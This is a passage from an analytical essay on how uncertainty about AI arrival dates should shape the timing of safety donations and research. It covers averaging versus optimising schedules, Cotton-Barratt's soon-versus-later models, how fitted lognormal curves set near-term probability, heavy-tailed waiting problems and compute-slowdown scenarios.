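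Details of the simulation may explain the gap. Dickens's model stops at a final year to keep the calculation finite. Cutting the Pareto off at year 20 and scaling up the remaining probability would raise the first-year share to 18%, but would also lower the median to about 5.5 years. The hand calculation fits the model's logic better, because the average of 1/T depends mostly on early arrivals and this Pareto has none before year 3.

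### Averaging compared with optimising

If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of progress, the best schedule divides the original fund among the years in proportion to their survival probabilities. Dickens's method is not designed to find the best schedule. The table applies both methods to the five forms, with a final date of year 30 for the optimising method.

| Form | First-year share, averaging | First five years, averaging | First-year share, optimising |
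|---|---|---|---|
| Known arrival at year 8 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Constant hazard | 25% | 63% | 9% |
| Uniform | 24% | 68% | 12% |
| Lognormal | 20% | 63% | 9% |
| Heavy-tailed | 27% | 60% | 8% |
| Two-peaked | 23% | 63% | 8% |

Uncertainty about the date raises first-year giving under the averaging method and lowers it under the optimising one. The heavy-tailed distribution has the highest first-year share under averaging and the lowest under optimising. The averaging result depends on the chance of very early arrival, because a donor who expected AI within a year would give everything at once. The optimising result depends on the expected number of years in which money will be useful, and a long tail adds many such years.

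Over five years, the averaging method is much less sensitive to the distribution's shape. All five schedules give away between 60% and 68% of the fund by then, close to the 62.5% that a donor certain of an eight-year timeline would have given. The schedules differ mainly in how much of that money goes out in the first year or two.

Dickens's earlier model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), did optimise, and its spending rate never exceeded 5% a year. The rise to around 20% in the 2026 model cannot be attributed to shorter timelines alone, because the method also changed.

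The optimising method is easier to justify if a year's work is worth the same whenever it happens before AI arrives. Dickens spreads his giving evenly because he is unsure whether early or late gifts do more good. He considered modelling that trade-off, along with investment returns, mixtures of several distributions and a gradual takeoff, but judged that none of them would justify the added complexity. Mixtures would be the easiest to add, because the averaging schedule for a mixture is the weighted average of the schedules for its parts.

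Peter McCluskey, replying to the essay, said he expects other people to donate more as they become wealthier and more aware of AI's importance. Neither method accounts for this. If he is right, the field is more neglected now than it will be later, as Ord also expects, and a donor should give more in the first year than the optimising column shows.

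## Probability of arrival in the next few years

McCluskey's point about neglect applies to research as well as to donations. Work on the neglected early case should achieve more, which can justify more direct work now than the probability of early arrival alone would justify. The probability needed depends on the size of this advantage, which Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate with two models in 2015.

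### Why work counts for more when there is less of it

Cotton-Barratt compared the problem of "AI soon", in which people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with that of "AI later", in which they first face it 20 to 70 years from now. He left out later dates because present work probably matters less for them.

He put the boundary at 20 years because he thought the best strategies diverged around there. Early arrival favours direct work, including work that assumes a particular kind of AI so that at least some cases are covered. Late arrival favours bringing people into the field, which can take decades to produce results. A high value for "soon" work therefore favours front-loading. A reader of the announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what such work would look like. The reply suggested studying the designs most likely to produce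 AI, methods of containing it, and data sets of human values, with the caveat that all of these might turn out to be useless.

The argument for the neglected case's advantage rests on not knowing how difficult a problem is. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a fixed amount of work solves a problem and anything less achieves nothing. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of that amount should spread their belief roughly evenly over its logarithm.

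Suppose the safety problem will take somewhere between 100 and 100,000 person-years. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of total effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years adds as much as going from 100 to 200 but takes ten times as much extra work, so each extra person-year is worth a tenth as much. This is the 1/x rule from the timing model.

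The rule fails if a necessary step requires a known minimum amount of work. If that step takes at least 1,000 person-years and the field will manage only 500 before AI arrives, extra work on preparing for early arrival achieves nothing, however neglected that case is. This problem was minor when the field had 20 years to prepare, but it is serious if only two years remain.

### The two models

The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. It compares the two problems by multiplying three ratios:

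value of soon work ÷ value of later work = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work will be to it, which accounts for nearsightedness, and r is the total relevant work the problem will receive, past and future. We divide by r because more total work makes each extra unit worth less.

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total ever done on a problem by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Under the 1/x rule, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the arrival date drops out of the calculation. What remains is the cost of adding 1%, which is lower if little has been done so far:

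value of soon work ÷ value of later work = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [h(later) ÷ h(soon)]

where h is the work already done on each problem. Cotton-Barratt thought it unrealistic that growth would depend only on past work and never level off, and he noted that both assumptions favour the later problem. He intended the two models to err in different directions, with the truth somewhere between them.

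His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. They discussed the probabilities before guessing, but not the other ratios.

| Ratio | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

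With these medians, the direct-value model gives the ratio calculated earlier, 3.3 in favour of early arrival. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

### How likely early arrival has to be

With the same medians, the ratios other than probability multiply to 15 in the direct-value model, so work on the soon scenario is the better choice when the odds of soon against later exceed 1/15, or about 0.07. In the growth model, the remaining ratio is 3, so the odds have to exceed 0.33. These thresholds are equivalent to soon arrival making up about 6% and 25% of the probability of arrival within 70 years. The colleagues' median odds of 0.22, equivalent to 18%, fall between the two thresholds, which is why the models gave different answers.

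The flip points are no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate them. Using the lowest guesses for both relevance and total work raises the first flip point from 0.07 to 1.4, and using the highest lowers it to 0.01. The second can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The results also depend on the 1/x rule for the value of extra work. If that value fell more slowly, as 1/x^0.7, a tenfold difference in total work would give only a fivefold advantage, and the first flip point would double to 0.13.

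Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason to expect too little work on early arrival, regardless of the models' results. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will conclude in hindsight that the chance was always close to zero, and anyone who spent 20 years preparing for it will seem to have wasted that time. Researchers who dislike looking foolish will avoid such work even if it is a good bet.

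Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015, and even a 2026 forecast that expects AGI fairly late puts the odds above both flip points. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Interpolating between these dates gives odds of about 0.7 that AGI arrives within 20 years rather than in the following 50, which is ten times the flip point of the direct-value model and twice that of the growth model.

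Ord's own forecast in *Broad Timelines* has a median of 2038 and leaves 10% for dates more than a century away, so his odds of early rather than later arrival are at least 1.25. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put much more probability on early arrival in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The low end of that range would give odds of at least 0.54, even if all the remaining probability fell in the later period.

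### Moving the cut-off to three years

Given forecasts like these, few people still argue about whether to prepare for AI within 20 years, and the debate is now about the next few. For example, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, and that direct work is most effective toward the shorter end of that range.

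The models still apply with a shorter cut-off, but the guesses from 2015 do not. A tenfold difference in total safety work is much less plausible between arrival in two years and in eight than between arrival in 10 years and in 45, where it is plausible. Past work is also harder to divide between early and late arrival, since most research on current models would be useful in either case.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose "soon" means arrival in about two years, "later" means about eight, and past and present work is equally relevant to both cases. Suppose also that the total stock of safety work grows 20% a year, so that by year 8 it is about three times what it was at year 2. Under these assumptions, the flip points can be stated as the share of the ten-year probability that falls in the first three years.

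| Comparison | Odds needed | Share needed in the first three years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work for early arrival against direct work for late arrival | 0.33 | 25% |
| Growth work for early arrival against growth work for late arrival | 1 | 50% |
| Direct work for early arrival against growth work for late arrival | 1.4 | 59% |

Neither of the original models makes the comparison in the last row, although it is the closest to the choice between testing AI models now and training students. It compares the value of direct work in the first model with the value of growth in the second. Early direct work adds to a stock that will be 1.44 times its present size by year 2, whereas growth work increases today's smaller stock by a percentage that persists. Early arrival therefore has to be 1.44 times as likely as late arrival to make up the difference.

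In the five distributions with an eight-year median, the first three years hold between 28% (lognormal) and 50% (two-peaked) of the probability of arrival within ten years. Under all five, it makes sense to aim direct work at early arrival, but not to give up growth work for it if growth really compounds as the model assumes. Anna puts the probability of arrival at 26% within three years and 76% within ten, a share of 34%, and would reach the same conclusions.

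Faster growth widens the gap between the two thresholds. At 40% a year, direct work for early arrival beats direct work for late arrival once the share of probability on early arrival exceeds 12%, because the early case is much more neglected. But the share needed to beat growth work rises to 66%. In practice, growth work is slower and less reliable than the model assumes (students take years to train, and some leave the field), so the true threshold for front-loading is probably well below the figures in the last row.

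Attention has also shifted since 2015. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against it and may even be betting on it. If he is right, the later case isn't getting three times as much relevant work as the early one. If the ratio is 1.5 instead, the share needed in the table's first row rises from 25% to 40%. The threshold is therefore higher for a safety researcher whose colleagues all expect AI by 2028 than for a government department that has done nothing to prepare.

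### How a fitted curve chooses near-term mass

These thresholds are useful only to someone who knows how much probability they assign to AI arriving in the next three years. Forecasters often state a median and one or two other dates, and a modeller then fits a standard curve through them. The modeller reads the near-term probability off that curve, although nobody asked the forecasters for it.

The lognormal is a common choice for AI timelines, and its density is zero at the start. Cook and Corlouer fitted a lognormal to two points from each user's forecast. They warned that this affected their alternate model, in which a community decides how fast to use up the people, skills and trust it has built, because the lognormal gave little weight to the next few years. They expected a distribution with more weight there to "inevitably imply a higher initial spending rate", though probably a similar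 schedule later on.

The size of the problem depends on the median and width of the distribution. For a 2050 median, the inputs were a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2075. Counting from 2022, the fitted lognormal gives about a 1% chance of arrival in the first three years, compared with 7% for a constant hazard with the same median. For a 2040 median, the lognormal gives 5% and the constant hazard 11%. The recommended rate of using up capacity was very low in both cases, at most about 3% a year, and the curve's slow start may partly explain this.

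Their two sets of results labeled "2030" show that the second point they entered alongside the median can matter as much as the median itself. In the main model they entered 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030, which gives an 8% probability of arrival in the first three years. The alternate model used 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, which gives 21%.

Using more of a forecast does not remove the problem. Cook and Corlouer also quoted the Metaculus community's October 2022 forecast for AGI, which had a lower quartile of 2030, a median of 2040 and an upper quartile of 2072 (8, 18 and 50 years from 2022). A lognormal distribution has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of these dates but not, in general, all three. They noted that each pair of dates gives a different distribution.

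A lower quartile of 8 years and a median of 18 years give a log standard deviation of ln(18/8) ÷ 0.674 = 1.20, where 0.674 is the distance from the median to a quartile in a standard normal distribution. Three years is then ln(18/3) ÷ 1.20 = 1.49 standard deviations below the median, so the probability of arrival within three years is 7%. The same method applies to the other pairs.

| Dates used | What the curve implies for the unused date | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Share of the first ten years that falls in the first three |
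|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | Upper quartile 2062, against 2072 | 0.8% | 7% | 22% |
| 2030 and 2072 | Median 2042, against 2040 | 1.4% | 8% | 27% |
| 2040 and 2072 | Lower quartile 2028, against 2030 | 2.8% | 12% | 34% |

All three curves fit the community's forecast about as well as anyone could ask. The last one misses the lower quartile by only two years. But it gives nearly twice as much probability to the first three years as the first curve does, and more than three times as much to the first year. In the rough calculation with a three-year cut-off, direct work for early arrival needed a share of 25%. The choice of dates alone is enough to cross that line. (So are smaller details. Measuring from October 2022 instead of treating the dates as whole years from 2022 raises the three-year figures to 9%, 10% and 13%.)

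The last curve puts the most probability on the next few years because it was fitted to the most distant date, 2072. A lognormal is symmetric in ratios, so stretching its right side to reach that date also stretches its left side towards the present. If a forecaster becomes more open to very late arrival but doesn't change her view of the next few years, the fitted curve will still give a higher chance of AI next year.

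Real forecasts do not always have this symmetry. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030. A lognormal fitted to those two dates puts the 10th percentile in January 2027, which matches his own. Lifland's median was January 2030 and his 90th percentile was October 2070. The same method gives a 24% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, whereas Lifland gave 10%. His long tail reflected doubts about whether progress would continue, but fitting a lognormal to it also raised the probability of arrival within months.

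Using other standard curves involves the same kind of choice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combined answers from 1,714 researchers by fitting a gamma distribution, another right-skewed curve, to each researcher's answers and averaging the results. The aggregate gave a 10% chance of AI that outperforms people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant hazard rate can nearly match both figures and gives about a 3% chance of arrival in the first year, while a lognormal through the same points gives about 1%.

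Fitting a curve distorts the average of a large survey less than it distorts one person's forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match each person's answers exactly, and the aggregate changed only slightly. But even when a curve matches every answer, its values for years the questions didn't cover are guesses.

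The three quartile dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel don't settle the probability of AGI by 2029. Lognormals through pairs of the quartiles give between 0.2% and 0.9%, after allowing for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on it this century. A straight line from zero in 2026 to the lower quartile in 2039 gives about 5%. Recent forecasting errors are a reason to distrust the lower estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it.

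A forecaster can avoid most of this by first stating her chance of arrival within one, two and three years directly, then using a curve only for the years after that. The early figures will still be guesses, but she will have chosen them herself, and she can change them without moving her median.

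## The long right tail

A forecaster who states her chances for the next three years directly still needs a curve for the later decades, where there is even less evidence to guide her. Some forecasters put a lot of probability there. Daniel Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI soon, but a reader of Ord's Forethought essay pointed out that his 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. A tail this long barely affects some decisions, but it can make never spending anything the best policy in a simple timing model.

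### How an uncertain hazard produces a long tail

If a forecaster thinks the hazard rate of transformative AI is constant but doesn't know its level, the hazard rate implied by their overall forecast falls over time, because each year without transformative AI is evidence for a lower level.

The heavy-tailed example, with its survival probability of 8/(8 + t), follows exactly from one version of this belief. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains the derivation, which Sozou published in 1998 for a different problem, the value of a promised reward that might never materialise. Suppose the forecaster's probability density for the true hazard λ is exponential, with an average of 1/8, or 12.5% a year:

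p(λ) = 8e^(−8λ)

For any particular λ, the chance that AI has not arrived by time t is e^(−λt). Her overall survival probability is the average of all these curves, weighted by p(λ):

S(t) = ∫ 8e^(−8λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 8 ∫ e^(−(8 + t)λ) dλ = 8/(8 + t)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. If AI has not arrived after t years, her distribution over λ is still exponential, but its mean has fallen to 1/(8 + t). That mean is her hazard rate, so it drops from 12.5% per year today to 6.25% after eight years.

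Economists know the same mathematics from a debate about interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that someone unsure of the right discount rate should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each rate) rather than the rates. For AI, this means averaging survival probabilities, the chances that AI has not arrived by a given date. If a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 30% a year, a constant hazard at the average, 16%, would leave a 4% chance of no arrival within 20 years. Averaging the two survival curves gives 34%. Almost all of that comes from the 2% case, so if AI has not arrived by year 20, her estimate of the hazard will have dropped to 2.1%.

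The belief about λ need not be exponential. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that a uniform belief between zero and some maximum also gives a survival curve that eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. If the maximum is 20% a year, the median is again eight years, and the chance of no arrival within 30 years is 17%, compared with 21% in the heavy-tailed example. The tail is heavy because hazards arbitrarily close to zero remain possible. If the forecaster is certain that the hazard is at least 3% a year, her tail eventually shrinks like that of a constant 3% hazard.

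Ord also shows that a heavy tail doesn't require a constant hazard. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, or to any fixed power of time, uncertainty about its scale still produces a heavy tail, though a thinner one. If the hazard rises exponentially, that uncertainty no longer produces a heavy tail. For example, if the hazard grows 30% a year, overestimating its starting level by a factor of ten brings the median forward by less than eight years. Someone who expects AI progress to keep compounding therefore needs another reason to expect a long tail, such as a chance that progress stalls.

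A model of this kind also needs a starting point. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic method for an event that has never happened, puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. It would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year of trying, if each year counts as one attempt. Tom Davidson found severe problems with this rule in his report for Open Philanthropy, the source of the framework that Epoch AI later explained. He replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the first year's chance of success and the date when the attempts began. The length of the tail depends partly on those choices.

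### Why the model recommends waiting for ever

With a heavy tail, the hazard rate keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually drops below any steady positive growth rate. From then on, rule two favours holding. The table gives the expected value of one unit held and then spent all on one date, using the heavy-tailed example and constant returns.

| Years held | Chance AI has not arrived | 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
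|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 44% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.38 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.55 | 11 | 1,600 |
| 200 | 4% | 2.1 | 850 | 19 million |

At 5% growth, waiting beats spending today only if the wait is longer than about 32 years. Beyond that point, the longer the wait, the better. At the same growth rate, the wait must exceed about a century in the lognormal example, which has a much thinner tail, and no wait beats spending today under a constant hazard of 8.7%.

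The model has no best spending date because waiting longer always looks better. Anyone who follows it will have spent nothing by the time AI arrives, and so will have achieved nothing.

Something similar happened in a discussion of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, when its author, Michael Dickens, reran the labour version of his model, with its 20% return on capacity-building, and let research labour shrink by 3% a year as people retired or quit. The resulting schedule was three decades of pure capacity-building, then about 30% of labour per decade on research until 2080, and then almost nothing but capacity-building "for the rest of time". Dickens wasn't sure he had set it up correctly, and his model was not the simple one in the table, but a schedule in which a field recruits for ever is a sign that something is wrong with the inputs.

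The same problem arises in other causes. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares real stock returns of about 5.2% a year with income growth of 2.6% a year among the world's poorest tenth. In its model, as long as returns exceed income growth, a donor who wants to help poor people always does more good by waiting.

The 850 in the table, for example, comes from multiplying a 4% chance that AI takes more than 200 years by growth of 22,000-fold. Ord warns that when a distribution has an infinite average, as the heavy-tailed example does, its far tail determines any calculation based on averages, and nobody has data about durations that long. A development that the model leaves out could cut the tail off. He is less worried about using such a distribution for medians or 90th percentiles.

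### Three repairs

It is reasonable to believe there is a small chance that AI takes a century or two, so the fault in this calculation lies in its other assumptions. It is much less reasonable to assume that the last unit of spending does as much good as the first, that growth never slows, and that only AI can make the resources useless. Correcting any of these assumptions helps, but a mild correction to just one is not enough.

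Returns to safety spending must eventually diminish, because it can't raise the chance of a good outcome above 100%. The value of holding all spending until a given date therefore can't exceed the survival probability at that date. Because that probability shrinks towards zero, the best wait must be finite.

Suppose x units of effort give a chance of success of x/(1 + x), and the stock would give a 10% chance if spent today. At 5% growth, the best choice becomes spending it today, because every later date gives less than a 10% chance once the risk of early arrival is included. At 10% growth, the best single date is around year 33, with a chance of just under 15%. Cook and Corlouer's model has a similar limit, since its probability of success follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as preparation improves.

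Milder diminishing returns, where each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, do not solve the problem. The best schedule then divides the original fund in proportion to each year's survival probability. In the heavy-tailed example, those probabilities add up to infinity, so each year's share is zero. After a reader questioned the use of this assumption in *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, the author recalculated with returns that diminish faster and found a best date for donating.

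Another catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, could also make the resources useless, so Cook and Corlouer apply a discount rate of 2% a year. This makes success in 2100 worth 21% as much as success in 2022. Rule two then compares growth with the hazard rate plus 2%. With constant returns, this stops the endless waiting only if growth is below 2% a year, so a donor earning 5% would still wait forever.

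With the milder form of diminishing returns, however, even a small discount rate is enough. At 2% a year, the expected number of years in which money is useful falls from infinity to 13 in the heavy-tailed example, and the donor should spend 7% of the fund in the first year. Cook and Corlouer's 90% confidence interval for the discount rate, which Cook says he may have spent only five minutes estimating, runs from 0.5% to 5%. Across that range, first-year spending rises from 4% to 11%.

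Growth has to keep slowing fast enough to stay below the falling hazard. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the community's money was growing 20% a year and that this rate would fall towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on American stocks. In the heavy-tailed example, the hazard falls below 8.5% within four years, so a donor with constant returns would still wait for ever.

Recruitment is more likely to level off. If a field grows 20% a year at first and that rate halves every five years, it can never exceed 4.2 times its present size. The best date for moving everyone into direct work is then about nine years away, when the field is 2.7 times as large. After allowing for the chance that AI arrives before then, waiting raises the expected value by about 32%.

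In Cook and Corlouer's full model, lower growth rates reduced the recommended spending rate, so slower growth doesn't always mean faster spending. They don't explain why, but a funder who expects to have less money later has more reason to ration what it has now.

Of the three fixes, limits on growth and on what spending can achieve are the easiest to defend, because a field cannot recruit more people than exist and work cannot do more than solve the problem. Adjusting the discount rate is also legitimate, but choosing a rate mainly to get a sensible answer would hide the fact that the model lacks the other two limits.

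### Slow projects

A project that takes a fixed number of years is simpler to assess, because its benefits don't compound while people wait. In his Forethought essay, Ord says he came to doubt that he had time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He now thinks he gave this worry too much weight. A book needs five years for planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and having an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives in that time, the book still keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, he guesses that, after taking timelines into account, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stay with it about half the time.

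The 80% is exact if the book does all its good at once. If its influence lasts, the figure also depends on when AI might arrive after year 5. Suppose the book would do the same amount of good each year for 20 years, unless AI arrives first, and we compare it with an identical book already in the shops. Each distribution below gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years.

| Form | Median | Value of the book in five years, relative to the book today |
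|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, survival 20/(20 + t) | 20 years | 85% |
| Constant hazard of 4.5% a year | 15.5 years | 80% |
| Uniform over 25 years | 12.5 years | 67% |

With a heavy tail, the hazard after publication is lower than it is today, so a book that comes out in time has more expected useful years ahead of it than a book already on sale has now. Under the uniform distribution, it has fewer. The difference is modest for a five-year project, and Ord's simple calculation is a good approximation.

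It is larger for projects that take decades. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen derives the value of starting such a project at date a instead of a later date b:

reduction in risk = sum, over all durations d, of (chance the project takes d years) × (chance AI arrives between a + d and b + d)

Starting a project n years earlier makes a difference only if AI arrives between the earlier and later finishing dates. The head start therefore raises the chance of finishing before AI arrives by roughly n times the yearly probability of arrival around that time. Benson-Tilsen's short answer is n/2 or n/3 percentage points.

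His example is the plan to raise human intelligence and then solve alignment, which takes about 40 years on average. With a 5% chance of AI catastrophe each year, starting in 5 years reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points compared with starting in 10, and by 4.2 compared with starting in 15. Starting in 10 years instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2. The approximation gives a result close to the first of these figures. The yearly probability of arrival around year 47, when the plan would finish, is about 0.45%, which adds up to 2.2 points over five years.

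For the distributions with an eight-year median, the approximation shows that a long tail has two different effects on a 40-year plan that starts today.

| Form | Chance the plan finishes in time | Gain from starting one year sooner | Gain as a share of the plan's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3% | 0.27 points | 8.7% |
| Lognormal | 5% | 0.27 points | 5.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 17% | 0.35 points | 2.1% |

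The uniform and two-peaked forms are missing because they rule out arrival after years 16 and 31 respectively, so the plan would always finish too late. The plan is over five times as likely to finish in time under the heavy-tailed form as under a constant hazard. But a year's head start is worth only slightly more under the heavy-tailed form, because the probability in the tail is spread so thinly over the years.

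The last column, which equals the hazard rate at the finishing date, shows why belief in a long tail is a good reason to start slow projects but a weak reason to rush them. Ten years of careful preparation that raised the plan's chance of working by a quarter would be worthwhile under the heavy-tailed form, but far from worthwhile under a constant hazard.

Benson-Tilsen's formula assumes that the plan's duration is independent of when AI arrives, and he concedes that speeding up such a plan by five or ten years may not be possible.

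### How much working time lies in the tail

A planner also needs to know how much of the expected time before arrival falls after year 15, which is the share of the area under the survival curve beyond that year. In the heavy-tailed form, the total area is infinite, so the share depends on where the calculation stops.

| Form | Share after year 15, stopping at year 30 | Stopping at year 100 |
|---|---|---|
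| Constant hazard | 21% | 27% |
| Uniform | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Lognormal | 22% | 33% |
| Heavy-tailed | 32% | 59% |
| Two-peaked | 27% | 27% |

Over a 30-year career, the uniform form is again the exception. Under the other four, between a fifth and a third of the expected working time comes after year 15, even though the median is only eight years. People deciding whether to train, recruit or found an institution should count that time. Over a century, the heavy-tailed form puts more than half of the expected time after year 15, so anyone planning that far ahead has to decide how seriously to take it.

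### Research that goes stale

These shares overstate how much the tail should matter to someone researching present systems. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of current work on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They converted this into a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years. With the correct gap, their guess implies that research loses between 4% and 16% of its relevance a year. The 3% rate they used in the model would leave 43% of the work useful in 2050, which is above their own range.

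The guess is rough, but a fast rate is plausible. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the design they run on. He thinks that if AI arrives in 2035, its core technologies will probably have changed in major ways by then, and other companies could well be in the lead.

Decay removes most of the tail's contribution to the value of direct work done now. In the heavy-tailed example, 35% of the probability lies after year 15. If research never became outdated and helped equally at every date, those late arrivals would account for 35% of its value. At a decay rate of 4% a year they account for 12%, and at 16% a year they account for less than 2%. A researcher testing today's models can therefore mostly ignore arrivals that far away, even if she considers them quite likely.

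Capacity loses less value than finished research because people can change what they work on. Suppose AI arrives in year 20 and research loses relevance at 10% a year. A study finished today will have lost 86% of its value by then. A student who starts training today and finishes in five years can then do new research every year, and much of it will be recent when AI arrives. Even with a 3% chance each year that the student leaves the field, decay removes only about half of the value of that work.

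This advantage depends on the kind of capacity. Cook and Corlouer expected influence over AI developers to fade much faster than research, partly because the companies that the safety community influences may lose their lead. Contacts at one company are therefore a poor investment for the tail, and general research skills are a better one. Forethought's essay on leverage suggests another example, building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and matters more if AI arrives late.

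Direct work can also build capacity. The same essay notes that research aimed at early arrival creates a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Cook and Corlouer say that outdated research can still reduce the effort later work takes, such as by having attracted talented people to the field. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay argued that work for short timelines generally transfers well to long ones, and better than work for long timelines transfers to short ones. If so, a safety team that expects to work on today's models for only a few years can make itself more useful if AI arrives late by training junior researchers and publishing reusable methods while it continues its direct work.

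## Distributions with two peaks

A forecaster may think transformative AI is likely to arrive either within a few years or after a decade or more, but unlikely to arrive in between. The usual reason is that companies have improved AI largely by using more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a system) each year, and the cost cannot keep rising at the recent pace. If this growth in compute is enough to produce transformative AI, it should do so soon. Otherwise progress slows, and transformative AI could take much longer to arrive.

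### Why the yearly chance might fall around 2030

Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, summed up the argument as "this decade or bust" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He noted that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year, but thought that limits on chips, electricity and the share of world output available for training would end that growth by about 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have made the easiest discoveries.

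In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050. One commenter expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would bring that date forward to about 2045.

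If every tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of producing transformative AI, the yearly probability depends on how fast compute grows. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the fast rate and 6.8 years at the slow one, so a hazard of 15% a year would drop to about 4%. The drop would probably be gradual. Another commenter on Nesov's essay expected a compute slowdown by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, since companies need time to make good use of larger systems.

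*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the case in which AI speeds up its own development through better software alone.

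### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Spending has so far grown faster than this argument might suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, more than Nesov's price for a 2028 training system, although Amazon's figure covers all its sites and businesses.

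Some big tech companies show signs of financial strain. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow had fallen to minus $42.4 billion over the past year and that Alphabet's shares had dropped almost 13% in a day. But Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualised revenue above $200 billion by the end of the year. Nesov's limit applied only if AI failed to become a huge commercial success, so revenue on this scale makes the limit less likely to apply.

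Chips may now be a tighter limit than money. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The leading developers can outpace the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about three years.

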